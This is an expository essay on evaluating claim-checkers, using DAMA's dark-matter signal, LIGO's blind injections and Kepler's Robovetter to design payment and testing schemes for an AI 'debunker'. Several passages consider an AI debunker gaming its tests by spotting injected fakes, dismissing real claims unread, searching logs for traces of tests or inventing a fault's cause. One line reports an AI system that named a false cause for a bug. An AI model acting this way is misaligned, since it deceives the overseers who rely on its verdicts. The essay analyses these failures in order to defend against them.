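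A rising background is hard to explain physically, because radioactive contaminants decay, and hard to reconcile with DAMA's published averages. A steady rise of 32 counts a year from 2003 to 2017 would have added about 450 counts, but the average rate fell from about 1,200 to 700 between the two phases of DAMA/LIBRA. To match the averages, the rate would have had to climb within each cycle and drop back before the next one, or drop sharply when the physicists replaced the light sensors in 2010.

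A plot of DAMA's total rate over time would probably settle the question, but Adhikari and colleagues note that DAMA has never published one. Martinez and colleagues add that the underlying data are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis. COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 have both released their data.

Physicists therefore have good grounds for rejecting dark matter as the cause, but not for accepting any particular alternative. To reject dark matter, they only had to show that its prediction failed in other laboratories. Nobody can establish an artifact without showing that a specific fault in DAMA has the right size, sign and dates. Bernabei and colleagues write that nobody has found or suggested a process that reproduces every feature of the signal. Even if that is true, it covers only the processes people have thought of.

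### The hypothesis that covers everything else

In a discussion with Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and excerpted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities, but nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Anyone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses therefore needs an extra entry, the catch-all, for "something else".

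The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony gave the catch-all a formal role in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, which he later defended in *Vindication*. On his account, a reasonable person gives each seriously proposed hypothesis a prior (its probability before the evidence) high enough that evidence could establish it. The catch-all holds the remaining probability, and a new explanation takes its share from that remainder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors could previously include in a diagnosis only through the catch-all. OPERA's loose fibre was likewise covered only by the catch-all until it was identified.

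Updating on evidence also requires a likelihood, the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood of the catch-all is hard to estimate because it includes explanations that nobody has thought of. In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991), Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, suggests comparing two specific theories, which does not require the likelihood of the catch-all. This does not help someone paying a debunker, who needs to compare a new effect with an error that nobody has identified.

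*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) keeps the catch-all but represents it with a set of probability assignments instead of one. A payer could similarly ask the debunker for a range of probabilities, then check whether the decision differs between the lowest and the highest.

### The card guesser

*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*, shows what happens when someone leaves out the catch-all. It examines a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. She had a one in five chance of being right each time, so in 37,100 guesses she should have scored about 7,420, give or take 77. She reportedly scored 9,410.

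If the only alternatives are luck and a telepathic ability that makes her right 25.36% of the time, the data favour telepathy by a factor of about 10¹³⁶. Unless the prior for telepathy is absurdly low, its final probability has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes did not believe the claim of telepathy, and he thought his disbelief was logical. He added a group of hypotheses he called "deception", which also covered innocent mistakes. The experimenters might have made recording errors or left out the woman's bad days, she might have used a small mirror, or someone might have invented the results. Each of these could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. The score therefore cannot help us choose between telepathy and deception, and the choice depends on which was more plausible beforehand.

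A more impressive score makes luck less probable as an explanation, and most of that probability shifts to deception. Jaynes concluded that this kind of experiment could never convince him. He notes that later work on these experiments gave more evidence of deception.

Jaynes also recognised the danger in this way of thinking. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes and a colleague met similar disbelief when they announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. They eventually won people over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on data they chose themselves.

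### A thousand to one

To apply the same reasoning to simpler numbers, suppose a laboratory reports a deviation that contradicts an established law. Before the result, the chance that an unidentified artifact affects the experiment is 0.01, and such an artifact would produce a deviation like this one with probability 0.1. The chance that a new law is at work is 0.000001, and the new law would certainly produce the deviation. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.001 for the artifact and 0.000001 for the new law, so the artifact is 1,000 times as likely given the result.

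The remaining prior, about 0.99, is on the hypothesis that the deviation is only a fluctuation. The table shows how the probabilities change as the deviation becomes more significant.

| Significance | Fluctuation | Unknown artifact | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 57% | 43% | 0.04% |
| 5σ | 0.03% | 99.87% | 0.10% |
| 13.7σ | Practically zero | 99.90% | 0.10% |

At 3σ, a fluctuation is still the most likely explanation. By 5σ, nearly all of its probability has shifted to the artifact. Collecting enough data to go from 5σ to 13.7σ barely changes the probabilities, because a systematic error grows more significant with more data, just as a real effect does.

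The seeker can still dispute the figure of 0.1. Bernabei and colleagues in effect do this by listing the features an artifact would have to reproduce. A seasonal fault could easily have a period of a year, but it would be less likely to peak near 2 June and affect only low-energy events in single crystals. If such details reduce the likelihood to 0.001, the artifact's lead shrinks to 10 to 1. Once the seeker has used up these arguments, only an independent instrument can change the ratio.

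How much a confirmation changes the odds depends on how independent the second instrument is. Let r be the probability that the second instrument would show the same deviation even if an artifact caused the first. Each confirmation multiplies the odds favoring an artifact over a new law by r. If those odds start at 1,000 to 1 and r is 0.01, one confirmation reduces them to 10 to 1, and a second makes the new law more likely. If r is 0.5, it takes ten confirmations to reach roughly even odds. If the second instrument shares the faulty part, as in OPERA's short-pulse repeat, r is close to 1 and no number of repeats will be enough.

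The prior for DAMA should be much higher than one in a million, because astronomers already have strong evidence that dark matter exists. If the prior chance of DAMA's detector seeing dark matter was 0.01, and the artifact's figures are unchanged, then after DAMA's result dark matter is 10 times as likely as an artifact. Someone with these priors would have been mistaken to dismiss the claim in 2003, when its significance had reached 6.3σ, by appealing to an unknown error, even though that appeal looks right in hindsight.

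The null results reversed the odds, but they could also be affected by an unknown error, which limits their weight. Taken at face value, a 4.7σ exclusion favours an artifact over dark matter by a factor of tens of thousands. But if there is a 1% chance that some shared property of the COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 crystals hides a real signal, the null results favour an artifact by a factor of about 100 at most, however much data the two experiments collect. That changes the odds from 10 to 1 for dark matter to 10 to 1 for an artifact, so a debunker should give a verdict of about 0.91. Null results from crystals with a different origin would raise it further.

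### Whether to accept the answer at all

The appeal to an unknown error is often correct, so a payer who rejects every verdict that names no fault would reject some correct ones. Until December 2011, "an unidentified timing error" was the best available description of what had gone wrong at OPERA. Amaré and colleagues note that dark-matter searches have reported various excesses over the past thirty years and that physicists have resolved most of them. The debunker may also be unable to find the fault, as with DAMA's unpublished data.

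Banning the answer would push the debunker either to accept claims it has good reason to doubt or to invent a cause, without giving it any more information. The Agon research system named a false cause for its inverted-reward bug even without such pressure.

The objection to this appeal is that no result from the original experiment can refute an unknown error. In the worked example, better data made an artifact more probable, and with the same priors it would do so even if the discovery were real. A debunker can also blame an unknown error for every claim without reading any of them. If it had done so in 2003 with a verdict of 0.95, DAMA would now appear to confirm its judgement, and the payer could not tell that the debunker had known nothing about the claim.

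This objection defeats a debunker that says only "unknown error". But a debunker can say roughly where the error lies without knowing what it is, which makes the answer testable. For example, the SABRE collaboration plans to install sodium iodide detectors at Gran Sasso and in a gold mine in Australia, where the seasons are reversed.

| Cause of DAMA's modulation | New detector at Gran Sasso | New detector in Australia |
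|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | Peak in June | Peak in June |
| Seasonal effect at Gran Sasso | Yearly modulation | None, or different timing |
| Fault in DAMA's crystals or analysis | None | None |

A debunker that commits itself to one row can turn out to be wrong, even though it has not named a fault.

### Pricing an unidentified error

The simplest rule is that a debunker who appeals to an unknown error must give a probability for it, so that the payer can score it once the claim is resolved. The contract then has to define precisely what resolves the claim. When Carlin and colleagues combined the first three years of data, they excluded DAMA's signal at 3.7σ in one energy range and 2.6σ in the other. If a contract had set the bar at 3σ without naming a range, both sides could have claimed victory. Requiring a probability also does not by itself stop a debunker from answering 0.95 every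 time.

It helps more to require the debunker to predict what a different instrument will measure. In 2016, a debunker that blamed something specific to DAMA should have predicted a modulation near zero in COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112, while the dark-matter interpretation implied about 10. The payer should reward such a prediction only if it differs from the seeker's, because a result that both sides expect can't show which of them is right. A debunker that says the modulation may or may not appear elsewhere should earn nothing.

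An unidentified error should also earn less than a named fault, because a named fault tells the payer what to repair. But paying more for named faults may encourage guessing. Physicists have suggested about a dozen causes for DAMA's modulation, and a payer who rewarded each suggestion would have spent a lot without learning the answer. Suppose instead that a confirmed fault earns a bonus B and a refuted one incurs a fine f. Naming a cause is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds f/(B + f). With a bonus of 10 and a fine of 1, that threshold is about 9%, which allows reasonable long shots but discourages random guesses.

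Under the last possible rule, the appeal lapses after a set number of replications, and the debunker must then name a fault or lose its fee. A simple count would have failed here. DAMA saw its modulation year after year, even after the physicists replaced the crystals and later the light sensors. A limit of three or even ten successful repeats would have forced the debunker to concede a claim that the evidence now contradicts. The payer should count only replications that replace the parts under suspicion, and should agree on a value of r for each one before the results arrive. The appeal lapses once enough of them succeed to make a real effect more likely than an unknown error.

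The seeker should face the same limits. It can explain away every null result by saying that DAMA's crystals are unusual, just as the debunker can explain away every confirmation by appealing to an unknown error. The seeker should therefore also have to attach a probability and a prediction to its explanation, which should no longer count if the prediction fails. A seeker that withholds its data should not benefit when the debunker finds no fault in them.

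Under these rules, a debunker that blamed something specific to DAMA in 2016 would by now have been paid for its verdict and prediction, but the bounty for identifying the fault would still be unclaimed. DAMA's crystals remain at Gran Sasso, held by Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics. Martinez and colleagues urge physicists to measure the crystals' purity, quenching factor, calibration and sensitivity to changes in the laboratory.

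## LIGO's secret test signals

Astronomers needed years to establish that the Lorimer burst was real, and DAMA's signal still has no confirmed cause. Someone paying a debunker can't wait that long to learn whether it dismisses real effects. Physicists who search for gravitational waves used a faster test called blind injection, in which they secretly added artificial signals to their data and checked whether their own analysts accepted the signals as real. The people running such a test know the right answer in advance, so they can score a verdict immediately.

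### Pushing the mirrors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space, produced for example when two black holes orbit each other and merge. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, looks for them with detectors at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, 4 km long in the main instruments, and compares their lengths. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other. Even a strong wave changes the difference in length by only about 10⁻²¹ of an arm's length, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, far less than the width of a proton.

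The light reflects off mirrors at the ends of the arms, so moving a mirror by the right amount imitates a wave. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) explains that LIGO's first-generation detectors did this with magnets mounted on the mirrors. The fake signal then passes through the same control system, electronics and software as a real one. The imitation is slightly imperfect because the magnets, unlike a real wave, exert a force on the mirror, and because the detector responds a little differently at high frequencies. Physicists can also add a simulated signal to the recorded data. These "software injections" require far fewer resources, but they do not pass through the instrument.

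Most injections were open, and LIGO marked them in the data. For the blind ones, a few selected members of the collaboration could secretly inject "zero, one, or maybe more" signals, according to LIGO's account. They sealed the details in an envelope to be opened when the searches were complete. The analysts knew the test was under way, but not how many signals had been injected, when they occurred or what they looked like.

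The possibility that there were no fakes was important. If the analysts had known that the data contained at least one, they could have kept lowering their standards until they found something, or assumed that the first good candidate was the fake.

### An injection during an earthquake

LIGO's fifth science run, S5, lasted from November 2005 to September 2007. Virgo, a detector near Pisa, joined for the last few months. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) describes two blind injections in the data from those months. One imitated two compact objects, with 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun, spiralling into each other.

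The injection happened to fall within a 30-to-40-minute period when earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. The search automatically discards unreliable data, using vetoes of different severity. A "Category 3" veto covers periods when a disturbance tends to coincide with detector noise, even if nobody knows how the disturbance causes the noise. One of these vetoes removed the injection from the main list of candidates.

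The analysts had planned a second stage to look for strong candidates that Category 3 vetoes had removed, so this was not clearly a false dismissal by an automatic rule. They learned the details of the injection after producing the main list but before starting that stage, so they knew the candidate was fake when they followed it up.

The follow-up favoured the signal. It had appeared in three detectors, two at Hanford and one at Livingston, whereas the false matches linked to the earthquakes involved only two and looked different. The signal was also stronger than anything in the analysts' estimate of the background noise, though that estimate could only show that noise would match it less than once in 14 years. Even with Livingston's data vetoed, it had stood out as an interesting candidate in the data from the two Hanford detectors. Abadie and colleagues write that they would probably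 have pursued it and ruled out the earthquakes as its cause.

They may well be right, but people who already know the answer can easily overestimate how well they would have done without it. The envelope should have stayed closed until the last planned step. Because nobody completed the test, it is fairest to score it as neither a pass nor a miss.

In the same data, Category 3 vetoes reduced the analysed time from 115.2 to 101.1 days. Without a second stage, a real signal arriving at a random moment would therefore have had about a one in eight chance of being discarded, however strong it was.

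### The Equinox event

The other injection, on 22 September 2007, imitated a burst lasting about 12 milliseconds. It tested a separate group, which searched for short signals of any shape. An automated search flagged it straight away. A year later, in *Follow up of the Equinox Event*, Blackburn (2008) asked colleagues whether they could claim a detection. One analysis program had ranked the event above its threshold and another below.

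The analysts estimated that noise would produce an event this strong about once in 43 years. But they had run several searches on different combinations of detectors and frequencies, which together were equivalent to 5.1 years of observation. The chance of noise producing at least one such event was therefore 1 − e^(−5.1/43), or about 11%. They considered this too high to claim a discovery, and neither confirmed the event nor ruled it out.

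The sociologist Harry Collins watched them argue about it for 18 months, as he describes in an interview about his book *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011). He says on his website, *Harry Collins's Gravitational Wave Project*, that the arguments were sometimes fierce.

Whether this counts as a miss depends on how the payer scores it. The analysts did not accept a signal that counted as real for the test, so a payer who allowed only "accept" and "dismiss" would record a false dismissal. But the signal was faint, near or below the strength at which the search found half of simulated bursts, and a good checker should be unsure about such a signal. Checkers can express that doubt by giving their verdict as a probability, and the payer can report the miss rate separately for weak and strong injections.

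### The Big Dog

LIGO and Virgo repeated the challenge in their next run. On 16 September 2010, LIGO's detectors recorded what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* recounts that the analysts called it the Big Dog because they had mistakenly placed it in the constellation Canis Major.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the candidate had a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston. The search required at least 5.5 in two detectors. Virgo was about a quarter as sensitive as LIGO, so the lack of a clear signal there did not count against the candidate.

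To estimate how often noise could produce such a match, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time by more than a gravitational wave needs to travel between the sites. Any match in the shifted data had to be an accident. With 100 shifts, they could only show that noise would produce a match as strong as the candidate less than once in 23 years. They then tried every shift that was a multiple of five seconds on four months of data, equivalent to 200,000 years of observation. This produced five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. A candidate could appear in any of six search categories, so they divided 40,000 by six and reported a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years.

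All five accidental matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. If the signal was real, it did not belong in an estimate of noise, and when the analysts left it out, they found no match as strong. They used the more cautious figure, which included the signal. A payer should make this kind of choice before anyone has seen a candidate, because afterwards each side will prefer the method that helps its case.

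The analysts also looked for an artifact. Seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors had recorded nothing that could explain the signal. But a loud burst of instrumental noise had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the signal ended. Such bursts appeared 10 to 30 times a day, so the chance of one in any nine seconds was only 0.1 to 0.3%. A debunker paid for naming a fault could have used this coincidence to make a persuasive case. The analysts showed that the signal had spent less than four seconds in the detector's sensitive range, so it did not overlap the noise. They also showed that removing the noise from the data did not remove the signal.

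An automatic rule might have made that argument unnecessary. Late in the run, the search began discarding eight seconds of data on either side of the loudest noise bursts. If the signal had arrived two seconds earlier, this rule could have removed it from the main search, although the analysts would still have checked the discarded data for strong events.

Other observatories took part without knowing whether the signal was real. According to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*, LIGO alerted robotic telescopes in the southern hemisphere and the Swift satellite, which photographed the sky over the following days. They found nothing. On 14 March 2011, nearly six months after the signal, the two collaborations met in Arcadia, California, where Jay Marx, LIGO's executive director, opened the envelope. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* reproduces their announcement,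 which says that they had just approved a paper reporting the discovery when the managers revealed that the signal was fake.

The main search had passed, but the test also exposed weaknesses. In the burst search, noise was estimated to produce such a signal once in 3.27 years, too often to meet the threshold of once in eight years (Hayama 2011, seminar slides). This is not very surprising, since a search for signals of any shape is less sensitive to mergers than one designed to match their expected shape. Estimates of the source's properties varied with the theoretical model, although together they covered most of the true values.

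The fake was also faulty, because the injection team had used old code that reversed the sign of one data stream and relied on a less accurate formula for the waveform. A payer should therefore check its injections as carefully as it checks its debunker, since a debunker that rejects a badly made fake may have done its job.

### A protocol for testing a debunker

LIGO's secrecy depended on trust. A LIGO technical note describes the injections as "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find traces of them. Colleagues with reputations to protect may follow such a convention, but a payer shouldn't expect the same of an AI debunker that earns more by looking. The payer can't simply restrict the debunker's access to the logs, because it needs them to find real faults, and injections leave traces in those same logs. The payer would have to store the injection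 records elsewhere and remove any trace of the injections from the logs before handing them over.

The injected effects should resemble real ones in both strength and form. Obvious signals would show only that the debunker accepts effects nobody would doubt. Some injections should be weak, and some should fall in noisy periods or near a harmless fault, as the earthquake injection and the Big Dog did by chance.

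The payer should add the effect to the data before the seeker analyses it, so that the seeker's claim reaches the debunker in its usual form, with the usual omissions. In S5, an automatic veto removed the injection before any person had judged it. If the organisers had handed the analysts a finished candidate, they would not have tested the veto. The fake results that Cui planted for AI agents tested the opposite error, accepting something false.

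The payer also has to decide in advance where to set the threshold for acceptance, how to score an undecided verdict, and when to open the envelope. Afterwards, the payer must remove the injected effects from the data, as LIGO did, so that nobody mistakes them for discoveries.

Injections make it much easier to punish false dismissals. In the earlier example of a hundred claims, the fine had to exceed 21.5 units because only one false dismissal in ten was discovered. Suppose the payer adds five injected effects, pays nothing for dismissing them, and charges a fine of c for each one dismissed. If no other false dismissal is discovered, blanket dismissal earns 100 − 5c. The good debunker, which wrongly dismisses one real effect in five, earns 91 − c, so it earns more than blanket dismissal if c exceeds 2.25.

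### How little a few tests establish

Suppose a debunker accepts all of n injected effects. Its true miss rate could still be high, because it may have been lucky. If it misses each effect independently with probability p, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Injections, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
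|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The three LIGO injections are therefore weak evidence of how often the analysts would have missed a real wave. If only the Big Dog counts, the miss rate could be as high as 95%. If the analysts also get credit for the earthquake injection, the upper limit falls to 78%. If the Equinox event counts as a miss, they missed one of three, which is consistent with a miss rate from about 2% to 86%.

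The number of tests is not entirely clear. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a page from LIGO's public data centre, lists six injection times in the 2009–2010 run, each for either a blind merger injection or a trial of the injection system. Abadie and colleagues write that only the Big Dog was coherent, meaning that it imitated the same wave across the detectors. The other five were probably trials, but a payer would need to know that before calculating a bound.

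LIGO's exercise was still worthwhile, because a single test can reveal a broken procedure even if it can't measure a miss rate. In *Big Dig*, O'Shaughnessy, who helped review the results, calls the exercise the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a source's properties.

Measuring the miss rate takes many more injections. At six months each, sixty tests like the Big Dog would take thirty years. An AI debunker that reviews a claim in minutes could complete sixty in a day, and several hundred would not cost much more. One miss in sixty would raise the upper bound from 5% to about 8%, so the payer does not have to demand a perfect record. But the formula only works if the tests are independent. If the payer makes sixty slight variations of one signal, a debunker that handles the first correctly will probably handle them all, and the result is little evidence of how it would handle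 other signals.

A payer can use a few injections that are hard to make to check whether easier ones are realistic. After detecting its first two gravitational waves in 2015, LIGO openly injected ten imitations of each by moving the mirrors, and compared the results with software injections. Biwer and colleagues found that the two methods generally agreed. One imitation fell just below the search's minimum strength because of ordinary variation in the noise, and a noise burst weakened another. The agreement justified using software injections in large numbers. NASA's Kepler mission also used large numbers of software injections to test its automatic vetting program.

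### When the test misleads

A debunker that can recognise injections can defeat the scheme. In the example above, it would accept the five injected effects, dismiss the hundred other claims unread, and collect 100 units without a fine. Its measured miss rate on the injections would be zero. Even without the logs, it might spot a fake by a flaw like the sign error in the Big Dog. Before relying on injections, a payer could reward a separate AI model for telling them apart from real effects. If that model does better than chance, the debunker probably can too. Injections can also disturb the apparatus. During a trial in August 2007, an error in one injection knocked the Livingston detector out of operation, according to GWOSC's *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*.

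Checkers may also dismiss a real signal as a probable test. The analysts had good reason to suspect that the Big Dog was a test. Abadie and colleagues' upper limits on the rate of mergers were 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rates astronomers considered realistic. A 90% upper limit with no detections corresponds to about 2.3 expected events, so at realistic rates LIGO could expect only 0.002 to 0.02 real detections in all its data so far. If an analyst put the chance of a blind injection at 50%, a convincing candidate was 25 to 250 times as likely to be fake as real.

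In slides for a talk, a member of the collaboration (LIGO (2017)) describes the temptation to call the event a blind injection and get some sleep, but also argues that the uncertainty was useful because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their prior belief. That may work for people who want to make a discovery and fear embarrassment. For an AI debunker, a payer can remove the temptation by defining the verdict so that an injected effect counts as real. The debunker then gains nothing by guessing that a claim is a test, as long as it can't tell which claims are tests.

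The possibility of a fake also adds work when a detection is real. When LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave in September 2015, the team immediately checked that nobody had injected the signal by accident. Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections during that observing run and, as of 2016, planned none for later ones.

The most serious limitation is that people can inject only effects they have thought of. The Big Dog imitated the type of merger the search was built to find. That search covered systems with a total mass of up to 25 Suns, partly because its patterns for heavier ones picked up more noise. The wave LIGO detected in 2015 came from two black holes with more than twice that total mass. LIGO had a separate search for heavy systems, but the Big Dog had not tested it. Early searches for fast radio bursts had a similar blind spot. A team that injected bursts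 only within the range its software covered could have recovered every one and still missed the real bursts above that range.

Accepted theory predicted gravitational waves, so they were not anomalies in the strict sense. A debunker that rejected every claim that contradicted accepted theory could have passed all of LIGO's tests. To catch such a debunker, a payer would have to inject effects that contradict accepted results, as Zhang and Li did when they reversed the evidence in gene data. People outside the project could design some of these effects to widen the range tested. Nobody can inject an effect that nobody has imagined, so the payer still has to follow up a random sample of the real claims that the debunker dismissed.

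## Kepler's automatic vetting program and its two error rates

LIGO's three blind injections were too few to measure how often its analysts would miss a real wave. The team behind NASA's Kepler space telescope could run far more tests because it used a computer program to check possible planets. The team measured how often the program rejected real planets and how often it accepted false ones, and published both rates.

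From 2009 to 2013, Kepler recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars in one patch of sky. When a planet crosses in front of its star, an event called a transit, the star dims slightly. This dip repeats once per orbit. The final search of the data flagged 34,032 possible planet signals, each with at least three dips and a combined strength of at least 7.1 times the noise. The team set aside 1,498 of them because a software bug had produced them.

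*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program named the Robovetter sorted the remaining 32,534. The resulting catalogue has 8,054 objects of interest, mostly signals that look like a transit or an eclipse, and 4,034 of these are planet candidates. The Robovetter did a debunker's job, because it looked for an artifact behind every signal and accepted only those for which it found none. However, these claims are not anomalies in the strict sense, since a new planet breaks no law of physics.

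Artifacts were common partly because the team had relaxed the search's own filters to avoid losing faint planets. Many came from pairs of stars that eclipse each other, or from stars whose brightness varies naturally. Others came from the telescope, where temperature changes made bands of electronic noise drift across the detectors. Because Kepler circled the Sun every 372 days, these bands often produced dips about a year apart, as a planet like Earth would.

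### The tests in order

The Robovetter examines each star's signals from strongest to weakest. If it has already attributed one signal to a pair of eclipsing stars, it rejects a later signal with the same period but different timing, because that signal is probably the pair's other eclipse.

It then checks whether the signal looks like a transit. It overlays the dips and compares their shape with known transits, looks for the smooth wave of a pulsating or spotted star, and checks that nothing else in the overlaid data is as strong. It also compares the dips' strengths. Three equal dips combine to √3 times the strength of one, so each has about 0.58 of the total. If the period is over 90 days and the strongest dip has more than 0.8 of the total, the signal is probably one large glitch that lined up with smaller ones by chance.

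Six further tests examine the dips one at a time. They discard dips with too much missing data, dips shaped like a known instrument fault, and dips that occur on the same day as an unusual number of others in the same region of the detector. Simultaneous dips suggest an electronic fault, which can affect many stars at once, because planets around different stars transit independently. The Robovetter rejects the signal if fewer than three good dips remain, or if their combined strength falls below 7.1. About 45% of all signals failed at this stage, though most signals failed more than one test.

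A signal that survives looks like an object passing in front of a star, but the object could be another star. The program therefore looks for a second eclipse in each orbit, dips that alternate between deep and shallow, brightness changes in a star stretched by its companion's gravity, and a deep, V-shaped dip. It makes an exception for hot giant planets, which can glow enough to produce a faint second eclipse.

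The last group of tests checks where the signal comes from. The Robovetter compares images taken during and outside the transit to see whether the dimming comes from a neighbouring star. It also compares the signal's period and timing with those of every other signal and of known variable stars, since a match suggests light has leaked from one star's image into another's. This comparison identified 1,859 false signals, including 106 that passed every other test.

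The program rejects a signal that fails any one test, and records which test it failed. Earlier Kepler catalogues had treated signals as "innocent until proven guilty", but Thompson and colleagues dropped that policy and accepted that they would lose some planets. With so many tests, small losses add up. A program with 20 independent tests that each wrongly reject 1% of real planets would lose 18% of them.

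### How the team measured both mistakes

To measure false dismissals, the team added one simulated planet to the pixel data of each of 146,294 stars and ran the normal search. The Robovetter vetted the simulated planets the search found and accepted 85.2% of them. This percentage is the Robovetter's completeness, the share of real effects that pass vetting. It excludes planets the search missed, which the team measured separately.

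To measure how often the program made the opposite mistake, the team needed data with the telescope's noise but no planets. One of its two methods was to turn each star's brightness record upside down, so that a real transit became a brief brightening, which the search ignores. The drifting bands of electronic noise look much the same either way up, so they still produced false signals, including the excess near 372 days.

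The second way was to reorder the years of data, with the fourth year first and the first year near the end, so that a planet's dips no longer fell at regular intervals. Scrambling is good at reproducing signals that arise when unrelated glitches happen to line up, but poor at reproducing the yearly bands. Inversion changes the shape of the sudden drops that cosmic rays cause. The team therefore combined the two sets. It also removed signals from stars with known planets or eclipsing companions, because an upside-down eclipse is easy to reject and would have made the Robovetter look better than it was.

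That left 28,735 false signals, of which the Robovetter accepted 119, or 0.4%. This is not yet the catalogue's reliability, the share of accepted claims that are real. To estimate reliability, the team had to work out how many false signals had escaped in the real data. If the program rejects a share E of noise signals, and it rejected J signals and accepted A in the real data, then about J(1 − E)/E noise signals escaped. The reliability is therefore

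R = 1 − (J/A) × (1 − E)/E.

This formula covers only noise from the instrument and from variable stars. A pair of eclipsing stars can still pass as a planet. When Thompson and colleagues checked the Robovetter against 2,713 objects that astronomers had certified as false positives, it accepted 106. Astronomers had identified some of these as pairs of stars only by using measurements from other telescopes, which the Robovetter did not have.

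### A 1% error rate and a half-false catalogue

For planets with periods under 100 days, the Robovetter was more than 85% complete and the catalogue was more than 98% reliable. For faint signals (strength below 10) with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, completeness fell to 76.7% and reliability to 50.5%.

Suppose the search finds 100 real planets of this faint kind. The Robovetter accepts about 77 of them and rejects the other 23. If only 50.5% of the signals it accepts are real planets, it must accept about 152 signals in total, of which about 75 are false.

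Those 75 passed because there were so many noise signals. The program accepted only 1.1% of the simulated noise signals of this kind, so there must have been about 6,800 noise signals for 75 to pass. A real planet was about 70 times as likely to pass as a noise signal, but there were 68 noise signals for every real planet, so the odds that an accepted signal is real are roughly even.

In the table, the Robovetter's two error rates stay fixed and only the mix of signals it receives changes. The second row has the same mix as the earlier example of a hundred claims, 95% of which are artifacts.

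| Noise signals per 100 real planets | Real planets accepted | Noise signals accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,900 | 77 | 21 | 79% |
| 6,800 | 77 | 75 | 51% |
| 20,000 | 77 | 220 | 26% |

Reliability therefore depends on the seeker as well as the debunker. If the seeker starts to file three times as many artifacts, the reliability of the accepted claims falls even though the debunker is as good as before. Tying the debunker's pay to reliability would penalise it for the seeker's output. It is fairer to base its pay on the two error rates, and to use reliability to decide how much to spend following up accepted claims.

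When artifacts are this common, reliability is also hard to measure. For faint long-period signals around all types of star, Thompson and colleagues found that the Robovetter rejected 98.5% of the inverted noise and 99.1% of the scrambled noise. These rates imply reliabilities of 24% and 51% respectively. They combined the two data sets, which gave about 37%, and suggested that the true reliability lies between the two extremes.

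The correction still matters, because astronomers use the catalogue to estimate how common planets like Earth are. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) estimates the number of planets within 20% of Earth's size and orbital period around stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler. Correcting for reliability lowered the estimate from 3.4 to 1.5 such planets per 100 stars, although both figures have wide margins of error.

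### Setting the thresholds

The team used the simulated data to choose each test's threshold. An algorithm varied the thresholds of the main shape tests from 2,000 random starting points, searching for the settings that came closest to rejecting all the noise while keeping 80% of the simulated planets. The best settings rejected 99.56% of the noise and kept 79.9% of the planets.

This procedure gives one percentage point of lost planets the same weight as one point of accepted noise. Among the faint signals above, one point is one of the 100 planets but 68 noise signals. A payer would probably want to weight each error by its cost, as in the earlier calculation of fines. Thompson and colleagues also tried maximising reliability directly, with similar results.

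The Kepler team started with the algorithm's settings, then adjusted the thresholds by hand, using confirmed planets and known false positives as a guide. Most of the simulated planets were faint and had long periods because the team wanted to test the hardest cases, so the algorithm's settings rejected many short-period planets in order to keep more of the faint ones. A payer who tunes a debunker on injected effects risks the same distortion if the mix of injected effects differs from that of the real claims.

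Users of the catalogue can set a stricter standard by keeping only signals with high scores. The Robovetter gives every signal a score between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of 10,000 runs the signal passes when the program varies the test results at random within their normal scatter. The table shows the effect of keeping only faint long-period signals that score above 0.6, with percentages from Thompson and colleagues converted into counts for 100 real planets found by the search.

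| Standard | Real planets accepted | False signals accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal thresholds | 74 | About 125 | 37% |
| Score above 0.6 | Just over 50 | About 9 | 85% |

The stricter standard loses more than 20 additional planets and removes more than 110 false signals. An astronomer who needs hours of telescope time to check each candidate would probably accept that tradeoff, but someone looking for a rare kind of planet might not.

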